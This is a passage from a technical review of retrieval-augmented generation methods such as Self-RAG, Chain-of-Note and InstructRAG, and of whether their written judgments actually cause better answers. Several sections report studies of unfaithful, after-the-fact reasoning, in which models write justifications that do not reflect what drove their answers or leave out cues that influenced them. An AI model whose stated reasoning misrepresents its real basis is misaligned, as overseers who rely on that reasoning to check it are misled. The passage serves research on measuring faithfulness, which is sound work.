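Users can change the weights without retraining the model. On ASQA, a higher weight for support made the citations more accurate but the text less fluent. Decoding can also apply a hard rule, such as discarding every sentence labeled "no support".

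### Tokens as text and tokens as numbers

A reflection token is part of the text, so it can influence whatever the model writes next, just as a reading note can. Its probability also counts toward a candidate answer's score, so it can change which candidate is chosen.

The order of writing limits the influence of the token as text. With r for the relevance token and u for the support token, the probability of one candidate and these two labels is

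p(r, yₜ, u | x, d) = p(r | x, d) · p(yₜ | r, x, d) · p(u | yₜ, r, x, d)

For simplicity, this leaves out the earlier sentences. The candidate sentence yₜ depends on r, so the relevance token works like a one-word note, which the model can likewise ignore. The support token comes after the sentence, so as text it can only affect later sentences.

The numbers are certain to influence a candidate's score because the effect is arithmetic. If the support score falls by 0.6, the candidate loses 0.6 points. The judgment is therefore a mediator by design in the choice between candidates, whereas with notes and rationales researchers have to find out whether it is one. The judgment may still be wrong, and the decoding procedure will then reliably act on the error. The numbers also carry more information than the labels, since two passages may both be labeled "relevant", one with a probability of 0.55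 and the other with 0.95.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which reflection tokens probably influenced the answer only as text. They prompted Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to reflect on the passages in the style of Self-RAG, without training it or reproducing the full system. On 2,250 questions with altered passages, accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary RAG and 67.0% with the reflection prompt. It was higher, at 73.5%, with a plain instruction to use the passages but override them where they conflicted with established facts.

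The reflection prompt raised accuracy from 58.4% to 69.5% when the passages contained swapped names, and from 56.0% to 65.0% when they contained logical contradictions. It did not help when they contained shifted dates, like the one in the 1899 passage. Accuracy there went from 68.8% to 66.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The plain instruction's advantage makes sense if the main problem is false text, because it tells the model to check the passages against its own knowledge, which labels for relevance and support do not require.

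### Results against the same data without tokens

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with Llama2-FT, the same base model fine-tuned on the same instructions and responses, but without the reflection tokens or retrieved passages. Both received retrieved passages at test time. The new test sets are PubHealth, which has true-or-false claims about health, and ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice questions from science exams. They also had the models write biographies and measured the biographies' factual accuracy. The table gives the results for the 7B models.

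| Test | Llama2-FT | Self-RAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 48.7 | 54.9 | +6.2 |
| TriviaQA | 57.3 | 66.4 | +9.1 |
| PubHealth | 64.3 | 72.4 | +8.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.8 | 67.3 | +1.5 |
| Biographies | 78.2 | 81.2 | +3.0 |
| ASQA, correctness | 31.0 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | +61.9 |

Self-RAG did better on everything except the correctness of ASQA answers. Asai and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from the training data alone. This is fair for the instructions and responses, but Self-RAG was also trained with passages and Llama2-FT was not. A direct-answer baseline trained with the same passages might have closed part of the gap.

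The large difference in citation precision (the share of citations that support their sentence) between Self-RAG and Llama2-FT is partly due to format. Self-RAG writes each sentence from a known passage and can cite it automatically, while Llama2-FT was not trained to cite passages. Automatic citation still helps readers check an answer, and Self-RAG had slightly higher citation precision than ChatGPT with retrieval (66.9% against 65.1%).

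### Removing parts of the system

Asai and colleagues trained the 7B model on a smaller set of 50,000 examples and removed one part of the system at a time to find out what each part contributes. They used only 150 questions from ASQA and skipped two of its tests.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages or tokens | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
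| Trained with the top passage but no tokens ("no critic") | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Full training, only the top passage at test time | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Full training, no support score in the ranking | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Full training, retrieves only if the model chooses "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Full training, never retrieves | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |

The "no critic" version has no reflection tokens and always works from the top passage, while the full system can choose among candidate answers from several passages. Either difference could explain its lower scores, so this version does not fully replace the direct-answer baseline missing from the main comparison.

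A fairer comparison limits the fully trained model to the top passage too. On PopQA, the fully trained model then scored 41.8% and the "no critic" version 42.6%. On PubHealth, the scores were 73.1% and 72.0%. So with a single passage, learning to write tokens made little difference on either set. We would expect this if the tokens help mainly by ranking candidates and have little effect as text.

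ASQA does not fit this pattern. There, the fully trained model with one passage scored 28.6, while the "no critic" version scored 18.1. The reason for that low score is unclear, since even the model trained without passages or tokens reached 31.0.

The full system scored 3.7 points higher on PopQA than the version with only the top passage, but it also had more chances to find the answer. To separate the effect of the judgments from the effect of having more passages, one would have to keep all the candidates and rank them by sentence probability alone. The closest test in the table removes only the support score. Results fell by 1.4 points on PopQA, or about 20 of its 1,399 questions, and by 1.5 points on the 150 ASQA questions, where chance could easily produce such a difference.

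On PubHealth, the fully trained model scored 73.0% without retrieving anything, only half a point less than the full system. Choosing good passages therefore cannot explain much of Self-RAG's 8.1-point lead over Llama2-FT there. More likely, training with passages and tokens improved the model in some other way, or the unfamiliar passages hurt Llama2-FT.

The model's own decisions about when to retrieve worked poorly on PopQA. The system scored 28.3% when it retrieved only if the model chose "yes", but 45.5% when even a low probability of "yes" was enough to trigger retrieval. The score of 28.3% is barely better than never retrieving, even though the questions concern obscure subjects that a small model is unlikely to know. The improvement from the low threshold does not show that the probabilities were informative, because the threshold may have triggered retrieval for almost every question,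 which is a good policy for PopQA.

More training data also raised Self-RAG's score on PopQA, from 45.5% with 50,000 examples to 54.9% with the full set. Llama2-FT did not improve significantly over the same range. Asai and colleagues suggest that Self-RAG would benefit from still more examples.

### How accurate the tokens are

The quality of a ranking based on reflection tokens depends on how accurate the tokens are. Asai and colleagues had people check a sample of 50 outputs from PopQA and the biographies. The annotators agreed with the relevance tokens 95% of the time on PopQA and 90% on the biographies, and with the support tokens 90% of the time on PopQA and 85% on the biographies.

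These figures are encouraging but imprecise. If 45 of 50 labels were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The sample also contained only final outputs, which had ranked highest, so most of them probably had favourable labels. It therefore shows little about how often, across all candidates, the model gives a bad passage a favourable label or rejects a good one.

In one published example, the model was asked who wrote *The Lie*. The retriever returned a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and the model answered that Harris was the author. It labelled the passage relevant and the answer fully supported, and gave the answer the top rating for usefulness. The annotators marked the relevance and support labels as wrong. The model had apparently confused the two titles, which would produce both the wrong answer and the wrong labels. A model's judgment of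 its own sentence protects least against errors of this kind.

In another example, the model wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010, although according to the passage he had stepped down in 2015. The support token correctly marked the sentence as contradictory, but the sentence still appeared in the output because the default score only penalises such candidates. The hard rule against unsupported sentences would have removed it.

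Asai and colleagues also checked whether Self-RAG's correct answers on TriviaQA and PopQA appeared in the retrieved passages. Only 2% did not, compared with 15–20% for other models. Some of the other 98% may still have come from parametric knowledge, but the low figure suggests that Self-RAG seldom answers correctly when the passages lack the answer. Chain-of-Note made its largest gains in that situation, by falling back on parametric knowledge.

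### The dispute over retraining

The original tests of Self-RAG used Llama 2. To compare it with InstructRAG on equal terms, Wei and colleagues retrained Self-RAG on Llama 3 8B and searched extensively for good training settings. It did worse than the direct-answer baseline on all five of their test sets. The table also gives the scores of their starting model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, with and without passages.

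| Test set | Starting model, no passages | Starting model, with passages | Self-RAG | Direct-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 22.8 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA | 69.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 56.8 | 42.8 | 56.6 |
| ASQA | 30.6 | 40.0 | 36.9 | 43.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45.6 | 43.4 | 32.9 | 56.1 |

The gap was widest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 23.2 points, and was 13.8 points on Natural Questions. On both datasets, Self-RAG scored lower than the starting model did without passages.

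Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculation. Knowing a particular set of questions helps on these tests, and the direct-answer baseline could train on each set's own examples. Self-RAG could not easily do so because its training data needs reflection tokens from GPT-4, and the comparison ruled out such outside help.

The training data supports this explanation. Self-RAG's original data includes 15,535 examples from Natural Questions, about a fifth of the number available to the baseline, and none from PopQA, TriviaQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA. But the explanation is incomplete. Wei and colleagues gave the starting model no extra training on these sets either, yet when given passages it beat Self-RAG on four of the five and tied on TriviaQA. Something in the retraining or the method must have made the model worse.

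The training data may have been out of date. Much of it is instruction-following examples collected for weaker models, and Llama 3 had already had better training of this kind. Wei and colleagues also report results for Self-RAG on Llama 2 7B. Switching to Llama 3 barely improved the score on Natural Questions (from 42.4% to 42.8%) and did not improve it on PopQA.

Self-RAG's design may also be at fault. It bases each sentence on one passage, which makes it hard to combine facts as 2WikiMultiHopQA requires. The passages there also lack the answer more often than not, so a system that sticks closely to them will miss many answers the model might know. Llama 3 has much more parametric knowledge than Llama 2, so it can lose more answers this way.

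Self-RAG's defenders could reply that the experiment compared a general system, which also handles essays and instructions, with specialists each trained for one test set. It did not compare tokens with bare answers on the same data. A direct test of the tokens would need labels for the training questions from all five sets, but GPT-4 would not necessarily have to produce them. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 only to train their critic, which then labelled the rest of their data and could label these questions too. Self-RAG would still have outside help that the baseline lacked, because the critic carries over some of what GPT-4 taught it.

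On ASQA, Self-RAG had higher citation precision than the fine-tuned InstructRAG model (69.7% against 65.7%), but a slightly smaller share of its statements had adequate citations (69.7% against 70.5%). With the same base model, InstructRAG scored higher than Self-RAG on both measures when it used in-context examples instead of fine-tuning (70.9% and 74.1%, respectively).

A more recent comparison is more favourable to Self-RAG. Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, tested it on rare facts, such as where a little-known person studied. Self-RAG 7B scored 54.2% under exact match, compared with 37.1% for RECOMP, a system that condenses passages before the model reads them. The researchers' own method reached 58.6% with a Llama 2 model of the same size and no fine-tuning. It searches with several phrasings of the same relation, but it relies on a much stronger model,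 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to summarise the results. Self-RAG's close reliance on the passages is probably an advantage on rare facts, because a small model stores little knowledge of them in its parameters.

### Corrective RAG and the separate judge

In Self-RAG, one model both writes the answer and judges it. Corrective RAG, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate evaluator. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the evaluator sorts the retrieved evidence into "correct", "ambiguous" and "incorrect" before the answering model writes anything.

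The judgment therefore affects retrieval, whereas in Self-RAG it affects which finished sentence is chosen. A system that judges the evidence this early could search again when every retrieved passage is bad, while Self-RAG can only rank poor candidates. A separate evaluator may also avoid repeating the answering model's mistakes, such as confusing *The Lie* with *Lying*. But because it runs before there is an answer, it cannot check whether a sentence follows from its passage. If the model reads the 1889 passage correctly and then writes 1887, only a judgment made after the sentence is written can catch the mistake.

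## Two sceptical views: the gains come from elsewhere, or the judgment follows the answer

The arguments for notes, rationales and reflection tokens all hold that answers improve partly because of the written judgment. Sceptics can object in two ways. The other-causes view is that the gains come from something else, such as what the model learned in training, and that the text it writes at answer time adds little. The after-the-fact view is that the model settles on an answer first and writes a judgment to match.

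### Two routes from passages to answer

Passages can affect the answer by two routes. On the mediated route, they shape the judgment, which then shapes the answer. On the direct route, the model draws on the passages as it writes the answer, regardless of how it judged them. Both routes are open in Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG because the passages stay in the input.

Parametric knowledge affects both the judgment and the answer. If a model has learned in training that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it can use this fact to write a note rejecting a passage that gives the date as 1899 and, separately, to answer "1889". Good notes and correct answers would then occur together even if the notes had no effect on the answers.

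*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes step by step before its answer. It distinguishes ways in which the instruction, the reasoning and the answer can be causally related. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common-cause structure, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. In a full connection, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning.

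The researchers changed one part at a time to see which structure applied. When they put wrong numbers into GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning on school maths problems, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. Suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction made almost no difference, so the structure for this task was a chain. When the model added long numbers, corrupting the reasoning barely changed accuracy (78.2% against 76.4%), but suggesting a wrong answer cut it to 22.8%. The same model's answers can therefore depend heavily on its reasoning in one task but hardly at all in another.

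### Direct and mediated effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, gives exact definitions of the two effects. Let D* be a set of passages and D the same set with a distractor added. Let J(D) be the judgment that the model writes from D, and let A(D, J) be the probability of a correct answer when the input contains passages D and judgment J. Then:

Total effect = A(D, J(D)) − A(D*, J(D*))

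Direct effect = A(D, J(D*)) − A(D*, J(D*))

Mediated effect = A(D*, J(D)) − A(D*, J(D*))

To measure the direct effect, a researcher adds the distractor but pastes in the judgment the model wrote without it. To measure the mediated effect, the researcher leaves the distractor out but pastes in the judgment the model wrote when it was present.

Suppose that D* contains the 1889 passage and the height passage, and that D also contains the 1899 passage. The probabilities are invented.

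| 1899 passage in the input? | Note in the input | Probability of "1889" |
|---|---|---|
| no | written without the 1899 passage | 0.90 |
| yes | written without the 1899 passage | 0.80 |
| no | written with the 1899 passage | 0.50 |
| yes | written with the 1899 passage | 0.30 |

The direct effect is −0.10, the mediated effect is −0.40 and the total effect is −0.60. The first two add up to only −0.50, because here the false passage does more harm when the note also supports it. Pearl shows that direct and mediated effects add up to the total in linear models but not in general, so it may be impossible to say what share of an effect passes through the judgment.

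These effects are easier to measure in language models than in medicine, because researchers can run a model on the same question repeatedly and swap the texts, while doctors cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. However, a pasted note may discuss a passage that is missing from the input, and the model may react to the mismatch.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied these definitions to written reasoning. They changed questions slightly, for example by asking whether Poseidon resembles Neptune instead of Vulcan. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, giving GPT-4 the original question with the reasoning for the changed one lowered accuracy by 40.0 points (the mediated effect). Giving it the changed question with the original reasoning lowered accuracy by 22.2 points (the direct effect). On maths problems, the mediated effect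 was 21.0 points and the direct effect 30.0. GPT-4's answers therefore depended on both the written reasoning and the question itself, in proportions that varied by task.

### The other-causes view

The argument has four steps:

1. A model that trains on judgments learns from more than the correct answers. The training text also shows which passages matter and why, which can change how the model handles passages even when it writes nothing about them.
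2. Systems that write judgments often differ from their baselines in other ways. They may select better passages, or produce longer outputs that a lenient scoring rule favours.
3. Each of these differences could raise the score even if the judgment had no influence on the answer.
4. A higher score than the baseline's therefore does not show that writing the judgment helped.

This conclusion is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much the writing adds. To find out, researchers need a third model that trained on notes but answers without writing them. Here is an invented example:

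| Model | Writes notes when answering? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer baseline | no | 60% |
| Trained on notes, answers directly | no | 66% |
| Trained on notes, writes them | yes | 68% |

Of the total gain of eight points, six come from training (60 to 66) and two from writing (66 to 68). A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all eight points to the written notes.

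The split of the gain between writing and training can depend on which is added first. Suppose the direct-answer baseline scored 63% when prompted to write notes without any training on them. Writing would then account for three points and training for five. The two points in the table measure how much writing helps a model already trained on notes, and some of that gain may come from the length of the notes rather than their content.

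Such doubts predate the three methods. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied two-part models, in which one part selects words or sentences from the input as a rationale and the other answers from that selection alone. They inserted misleading sentences into the input, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. Accuracy on the beer reviews fell by about 6 points for the two-part models and by 34.3 points for a model that read the whole input. The two-part models also lost less on three of the other four tasks, although on one of these, SQuAD, they still scored lower because they had started so far behind.

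The doubt is about what the models learned from good rationales. When the researchers trained one of the selecting models on rationales that people had marked, it became less robust, and its loss on FEVER, a fact-checking set, grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points. It selected more of the right sentences but also more of the inserted ones. The researchers then added random Wikipedia sentences to the training inputs and taught the model not to select them, which cut the loss to 3.9 points.

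Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, isolated the effect of training on free-text explanations. Their models gave the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the answer and any change had to come from the weights. Training on explanations sometimes made the models rely less on misleading patterns in the training data, such as the word "sleeping" often appearing with the label "contradiction", when there were few training examples. It tended to make them rely more on such patterns when there were many.

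Later work gave stronger support to the view that the gains come from elsewhere. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on explanations from a larger model, and varied where the explanation appeared and whether its words were in order. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

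| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9 |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2 |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 32.7 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 72.0 |

Models trained to answer before explaining did best, although they had no written explanation to draw on when they answered. Even shuffled explanations helped, as long as they came after the answer. A few important words from each explanation worked as well as the whole text. The extra training text seems to have taught the models which words in a question matter to the answer.

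The models had at most about 2 billion parameters and answered commonsense questions without retrieved passages. Writing a note on five passages may contribute more to the answer than these explanations did, because the model has to compare texts it hasn't seen before. But the experiment does show that a gain from training on explanations can remain, and even grow, when the model answers without writing one.

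In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), a small model learns to give the answer and the explanation as separate tasks. A short prefix selects the task, so users can ask for the answer alone. But *SCOTT* (2023) points out that an explanation written separately or after the answer cannot affect the decision, so it is not guaranteed to be faithful.

### The after-the-fact view

Putting the judgment before the answer does not guarantee faithfulness, meaning that the judgment actually guided the answer. A model has processed the question and every passage before it writes the first word of a note, so it may already favour an answer. Because notes and answers agree in the training examples, the model can learn to write a note that suits the answer it favours. The reader would see a sensible note followed by a matching answer, just as if the note had guided the choice.

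InstructRAG's training data makes this more plausible, since the model wrote each training rationale with the correct answer in its prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that reasoning written this way becomes anchored to the answer and differs from what a model must produce without the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a model to reason after the fact, using prompts that stated the answer and asked for plausible reasoning. InstructRAG's fine-tuning prompts, unlike these, leave out the answer, but the model could still base its rationale on its own guess.

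The general concern dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options in their experiment could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's reasoning affected its answer by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with dots. On three of eight tasks, a 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer without its reasoning more than 90% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, possibly because a capable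 model can often find the answer without writing anything.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) later tested whether a model's internal activations reveal its answer before it reasons. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, they recorded the activations of five models with up to 9 billion parameters just before reasoning began. On three of four tasks, a simple classifier could usually predict the final answer from these activations. It did worse on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

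They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. In one case, the model switched its answer and wrote, in support of the new answer, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This looks like an explanation made up to fit the answer. But the push continued throughout the reasoning, so it may have first produced the false statement, which then helped produce the wrong answer.

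A model can also change an answer it reached early. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On one task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. Models could therefore follow reasoning supplied to them even when they did not need their own. This means a test that edits a model's judgment can find an influence on the answer that the original judgment did not have.

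How often reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how the model was trained. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that models favoured before and after reasoning. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Chain-of-Note also trains a small model on a stronger one's text, so its notes may influence the answer more than the after-the-fact view suggests.

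*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in a medical model. Before reasoning, the model gave the option it would eventually choose an average probability of 0.75. After it was trained on another model's reasoning, this fell to 0.64, which is still a strong early preference among four options.

### Helping and being faithful are different things

The two sceptical views are independent, because a judgment can help without being faithful. Suppose the model picks the 1889 passage because it comes first in the list, but writes that the passage is more detailed. The stated reason is false, but writing it may still keep the model from copying 1899 later, and so improve the answer.

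A judgment can also be faithful without helping. The model may correctly write that it relies on the 1889 passage, even though it would have used the same passage without writing anything. Lanham and colleagues likewise warn that reasoning written after the conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues inserted a wrong answer as a cue, either attributing it to a Stanford professor or hiding it in data attached to the question. When imitation-trained models wrote reasoning that did not acknowledge the cue, the probability they gave the suggested answer often still rose as they reasoned. A model trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged the cue in its reasoning, but the probability it gave the suggested answer was high from the start and hardly changed.

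Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the influence of reasoning that appears not to mention a hint. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's suggested answer, and gave it to the model without the suggestion. The reasoning still shifted the answer towards the professor's choice for all three models on all three tasks. However, their automatic check caught only 31% of mentions, so some of this reasoning may have mentioned the suggestion.

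The strength of a model's prior belief can make the two properties look more closely related than they are. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their beliefs were strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. Studies of retrieved passages should therefore separate questions the model can answer unaided from those it cannot.

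The same problem arises when models judge other people's texts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked models to compare two summaries and explain their choice. Changing the summaries' source labels shifted both the choices and the explanations, although the summaries stayed the same. A model could likewise write a reading note that praises a passage's content when it had responded to the passage's source or place in the list.

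### What each view predicts

Researchers can remove the judgment, produce it differently, edit it, or compare it with the passages that influenced the answer. The table shows what each view predicts in its pure form. "The filtering view" is the argument for notes and rationales, and "the ranking view" is the argument for reflection tokens. A system may fit more than one row, as in the invented example where training adds six points and writing adds two.

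| View | Remove the judgment | Produce it differently | Edit it | Compare it with the passages used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering view | Most of the gain disappears. | More accurate judgments lead to better answers. | The answer changes to fit the edited judgment. | The judgment usually names the passages that influenced the answer. |
| Ranking view | The gain disappears when the scores no longer rank the candidates. | Another judge of equal accuracy works equally well. | A changed score can change which candidate wins, but not what the candidates say. | No firm prediction: the scores only need to favour good candidates. |
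| Other-causes view | Most of the gain remains if training, passages and scoring stay the same. | The gain depends on the training text, the passages or the scoring rule, not on the judgment written at answer time. | The answer rarely changes. | No prediction: the judgment may be faithful or not. |
| After-the-fact view | The answer rarely changes. | The judgment changes to suit whichever answer the model favours. | The answer usually stays the same, even if it no longer fits the judgment. | The judgment often names passages that suit the answer but did not influence it. |

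## Do the gains remain when the judgment is not written at answer time?

One way to test whether a written judgment improves the answer is to stop the model from writing it. Chain-of-Note includes an early test of this kind, although the aim of the test was to make the system faster.

### Chain-of-Note's hybrid training

In their hybrid training method, Yu and colleagues spent half of the training time teaching Llama 2 7B to write notes before its answer and the other half teaching it to answer directly, with a different prompt word for each kind of example. At test time they used only the direct-answer prompt, so the model wrote no notes. They hoped it would still reason in its internal activations.

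The time per question fell from 12.02 seconds to 0.61 seconds. Yu and colleagues plot accuracy at each noise ratio and describe the hybrid model as slightly less robust than the model that writes notes, but consistently better than the baseline.

Notes added so little at most noise ratios that a hybrid described as "slightly" worse could have lost a large part of the gain. When every passage was a distractor, notes added much more, so a hybrid that was only slightly worse must have kept most of the gain.

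The model can therefore benefit from notes without writing them at answer time, possibly because it was trained on them.

The experiment also cannot show exactly how much the writing adds, because the two models differ in training as well as in output. One trained on notes all the time and the other only half the time. The experiment lacks a run of the hybrid model with its note-writing prompt. That run would use the same weights, so any difference between the hybrid model's two scores would come from the writing. Testing whether the notes mattered as training text would also require a model trained on the same mixture, with unrelated text in place of the notes.

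### Judging relevance with and without reasoning

A model can also judge passages without answering a question, so the judgment can be studied alone. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, did this with rerankers, which reorder search results. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on about 386,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. Each example had a query, a passage, reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1, and the label "true" (relevant) or "false". They trained one version of each model to write the reasoning and then the label, and another on the same examples without the reasoning.

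Both versions score a passage as Self-RAG scores relevance, by dividing the probability of the favourable label by the combined probability of both labels. In the version that reasons, these probabilities also depend on the reasoning it has just written. Jedidi and colleagues then tested this version with its reasoning switched off. They filled in the reasoning section themselves with a statement that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to the label.

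The table gives NDCG@10, a standard ranking score that is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. BRIGHT is a set of queries, such as coding and maths problems, for which finding the right passage takes reasoning.

| Model size | Test | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning | Trained with reasoning, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
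| 1.5B | BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 3B | BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The version trained without reasoning scored higher than the version trained with it at every size on both tests. At 7B, switching off the trained reasoner's reasoning raised its scores on both tests, and on BRIGHT it then scored almost as high as the version trained without reasoning. For the smallest model, switching the reasoning off lowered the BRIGHT score from 15.6 to 11.6.

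The low BRIGHT scores call for some caution. The initial search, which used queries that GPT-4 had expanded, scored 27.0 before any reranking. All the 1.5B and 3B rerankers scored below that, so they made the order worse. At 7B, reranking raised the score by 4.0 points without reasoning and by 0.8 with it.

### Why reasoning can hurt a ranking

Jedidi and colleagues blame polarised scores. Once the model has written that a passage is relevant, it is almost certain to write "true", so the passage scores close to 1 even if it is only partly relevant. On one MS MARCO test, the 7B version trained without reasoning gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The version trained with reasoning gave almost no passages a score in that range, but with its reasoning switched off, it gave 21.4% of them one.

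In one example, the query asked how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mainly compared jammed fingers with broken ones. The model wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant", concluded that the answer was "true", and scored the passage 0.999. The version trained without reasoning scored it 0.374.

This matters for ranking because a ranking depends on the order of the scores, while a yes-or-no classification depends only on whether each score is above a threshold. Suppose three passages are candidates for the Eiffel Tower question. One gives the opening year, one says only that the tower opened for a World's Fair, and one gives the height. The scores are invented.

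| Passage | Graded scores | Polarised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the opening year | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Mentions the World's Fair | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| Gives the height | 0.05 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both sets of scores classify the passages identically. Only the graded scores put the passage with the year first.

Jedidi and colleagues found that the 7B model trained to reason classified passages better with reasoning switched on than off in four of the five MS MARCO tests. They measured this by F1, which combines the share of selected passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages selected. On the first test, for example, reasoning raised F1 from 70.2 to 73.2. But the version trained without reasoning beat the reasoning model on all five tests, so the experiment does not show that learning to reason makes a better classifier.

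If polarisation is the problem, less extreme scores should help. Jedidi and colleagues had the 7B reasoner judge each passage eight times and averaged the scores. This raised its results to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT, but both were still below those of the version trained without reasoning.

Later work suggests that polarisation is only part of the explanation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the version without reasoning still did better in nearly every case. Training the reasoning models on five levels of relevance instead of two improved them in most cases, but they still did worse than models trained on the same levels without reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised their classification accuracy to that of the models without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons, but they still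 ranked passages less well in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a label, then a rationale, then the label again. They ranked the passages once by the probabilities at the first label and once by those at the second.

| Label used for ranking | MS MARCO, 2019 test | MS MARCO, 2020 test | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
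| Before the rationale | 72.7 | 69.2 | 22.0 |
| After the rationale | 68.2 | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| From a model trained without rationales | 71.2 | 69.1 | 23.5 |

The rationale made the ranking worse within a single response. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state holds fine distinctions between passages that are lost when the model writes its judgment. The last row also bears on hybrid training, because it gives little sign that rationales are valuable as training text. On two tests, the label given before the rationale was slightly better than the label from a model trained without rationales, and on the third it was worse.

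These results support Self-RAG's way of judging relevance, since it writes its relevance token without reasoning first and uses the token's probability as a score. They are less informative about reading notes and rationales. A model answering a question has to find the useful statements in five or ten passages and combine them, rather than rank a hundred passages. A phrase such as "somewhat relevant" can still guide the answer even if it would not change a score.

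### Gains from prompting alone

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 without training it, so training cannot explain any gain from writing notes. They gave it the same passages with three prompts and no sample responses. One prompt asked for the answer, one for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and one for reading notes. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained a correct answer and shows how GPT-4 did without passages.

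| Prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 54.0 | 74.2 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| Passages, direct answer | 61.8 | 70.6 | 56.8 | 63.1 |
| Passages, step-by-step reasoning | 63.6 | 71.2 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| Passages, reading notes | 63.8 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 65.7 |

Notes raised the average from 63.1% to 65.7%, and step-by-step reasoning produced half of that gain. The remaining advantage of notes comes almost entirely from TriviaQA, where the passages had lowered GPT-4's score by 3.6 points and notes brought it back to slightly above its level without passages. On the other two sets, notes beat step-by-step reasoning by less than half a point. So notes seem to have been especially useful where the model knew more than the passages offered.

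Wei and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, testing InstructRAG with sample questions in the prompt that had either rationales or only short answers. The figures below are averages over their five test sets.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 43.0 | 52.8 |
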